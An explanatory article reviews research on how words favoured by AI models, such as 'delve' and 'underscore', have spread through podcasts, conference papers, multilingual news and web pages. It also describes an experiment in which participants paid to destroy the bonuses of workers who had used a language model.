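An earlier study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared speech and writing within one profession, using more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. The researchers tracked eight words that ChatGPT tends to use, including "significant", "crucial" and "additionally". At one conference, where they could compare papers with the talks about them, the words had become more common in both by 2024, but the rise was smaller in the talks. Speakers may have let a model write some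 of their abstracts and only partly absorbed its style, but it is equally possible that some drafted their talks with ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but some of those talks may also have been drafted with ChatGPT.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, avoided most scripted speech by using 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. They compared episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of 87 of their synonyms hardly changed.

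The frequency of "delve" rose by 47%, very close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the count rose from only about 31 uses to about 50, so the increase could be chance. The word also remained rare. At 150 words a minute, a listener would have heard it about once in 38 hours of talk before 2022 and once in 26 hours afterwards.

The two podcast studies disagree about some words. "Crucial" rose in Yakura and colleagues' data but fell by 25% in Anderson and colleagues' smaller study. The smaller study took equal numbers of old and new episodes from each podcast, but episode lengths varied. Lex Fridman's interview show supplied 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so his guests' word choices could have shifted the averages. The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. It supports the general pattern but is weak evidence about any particular word.

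### Changes in writing

Written records show far larger changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI? (2026)* covers 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The word "delve" became nine times as common in these papers between 2022 and 2024, compared with a rise of 44% in podcasts. By 2026 it had fallen back to its 2022 level. Papers that never mentioned language models showed almost the same rise in 2024, so researchers quoting ChatGPT can't have caused it.

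Some other words have followed very different trends in writing and speech. "Underscore" became about ten times as common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2026, but it was one of the few AI-favoured words that clearly declined in podcasts. "Showcase" fell back in the papers but kept its gains in speech. The comparison is rough because CHI authors are a small and unusual group. Still, it fits the idea that word counts in writing now partly reflect which words current models prefer, while speakers have their own habits, which can outlast a model.

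The CHI papers also show why AI shouldn't be credited with every change. Average word length had been steady for four decades before it began to climb around 2021 or 2022, and fashionable verbs started to spread in titles around 2020. The first papers that could have been written with ChatGPT's help appeared in 2024, so AI may have sped these trends up but didn't start them.

It is also unclear whether writing is becoming more uniform. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. In the CHI papers, the vocabulary within each paper became more varied after 2023. The share of four-word phrases that papers had in common rose slightly from 2021 and returned to its old level in 2026. These findings can all be true,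 because writers can each use a wider range of words while their writing becomes more alike in other ways.

The podcast studies cover only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extended the search to news articles. Juzek had a GPT-4.1 model complete the first halves of real sentences and identified the words it used more often than the journalists had. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, which suggests that the model's tendencies carry over between languages. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% rarer. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Because journalists can paste in AI-generated text, these results don't show that people have changed how they talk.

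How much AI writing people come across is a separate question. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language web pages. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. More than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release did. In 2026, about 9% of pages on .com addresses showed these signs, compared with about 1% on .edu or .gov addresses.

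The 10% figure is the more reliable of the two main figures. The Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, reports that only 10–15% of pages have a publication date that a program can read, and these pages may not be typical. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. By either figure, people who read recent web pages probably encounter AI prose regularly, even if they don't use a chatbot.

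Bestvater and colleagues also found that words that AI overuses had risen on recent pages from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26. Constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they were still rare. AI-written text could explain the rise in overused words even if people write as they did before. If human writers still use these words 12 times per 10,000 words and AI writes 35% of the text, AI would have to use them about 52 times per 10,000 words, a little over four times the human rate, to produce the whole increase. That is quite possible, since the words were chosen because AI overuses them.

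### Paying to punish people who use AI

Saying "delve" instead of "explore" is at most a convention. Listeners understand both, and nobody disapproved of speakers who kept saying "explore" while "delve" was spreading. People later disapproved of "delve", so if any social norm has formed around the word, it is one against sounding like a machine.

An experiment on a related norm, against relying on AI, used money to measure disapproval. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people 20 pence for each correct count of small pictures in five grids, such as frogs hidden among broccoli. Some people had a button that showed them the correct answer from a language model, and the rules allowed them to use it.

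The researchers then gave 491 other people in Britain 40 pence each, and they could keep the money or spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of workers who had got all five answers right. Each penny spent destroyed five pence, and nobody gained from it. Each person made 13 such decisions about workers who had used the model to different degrees, and the researchers carried out one at random.

| Grids solved with the model | Bonus destroyed when use was observed | Bonus destroyed when workers reported their own use |
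|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 32% |

People destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when the worker had no access to the model, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. Above that baseline, punishment rose with every extra use of the model. Much of it came from a harsh minority, since half the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus of someone who had relied on the model completely. Destroying 36% of a bonus cost only about seven pence, and participants had just a 1 in 13 chance of having to pay.

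Workers who said they had not used the model lost slightly more than workers whom the researchers had observed not using it. The difference is real but less than two percentage points, far smaller than the penalty for relying on the model. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that honest people face suspicion whatever they do. Hohenstein and colleagues found similar misplaced suspicion about suggested replies.

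Willingness to pay for punishment is much closer to a social norm than a word count is. But the norm may predate AI. Many people think pay should reflect effort, and a worker who presses a button earns a pound with almost no effort. The experiment didn't include workers who took another permitted shortcut, such as copying the answers from a printed sheet. If people punished those workers just as much, using AI would just be a new way to break an old norm. Niszczota and Grützner also didn't ask participants whether they thought others would disapprove, a belief that Bicchieri's account of norms requires.

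Such a norm could weaken as AI use spreads. Participants who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less steeply as the worker's use rose. This may be because using AI makes people more lenient, or because lenient people are more willing to use it. Repeating the experiment every year with new participants would show whether the penalty is shrinking.

The experiment also doesn't show whether participants would punish people who only sound like AI. Researchers could show participants two descriptions of the same picture, one with "delve" and "meticulous" and one without, and tell them that both writers had worked alone. If participants still paid to punish the writer who used those words, the norm against using AI would have become a norm about how people may speak and write.
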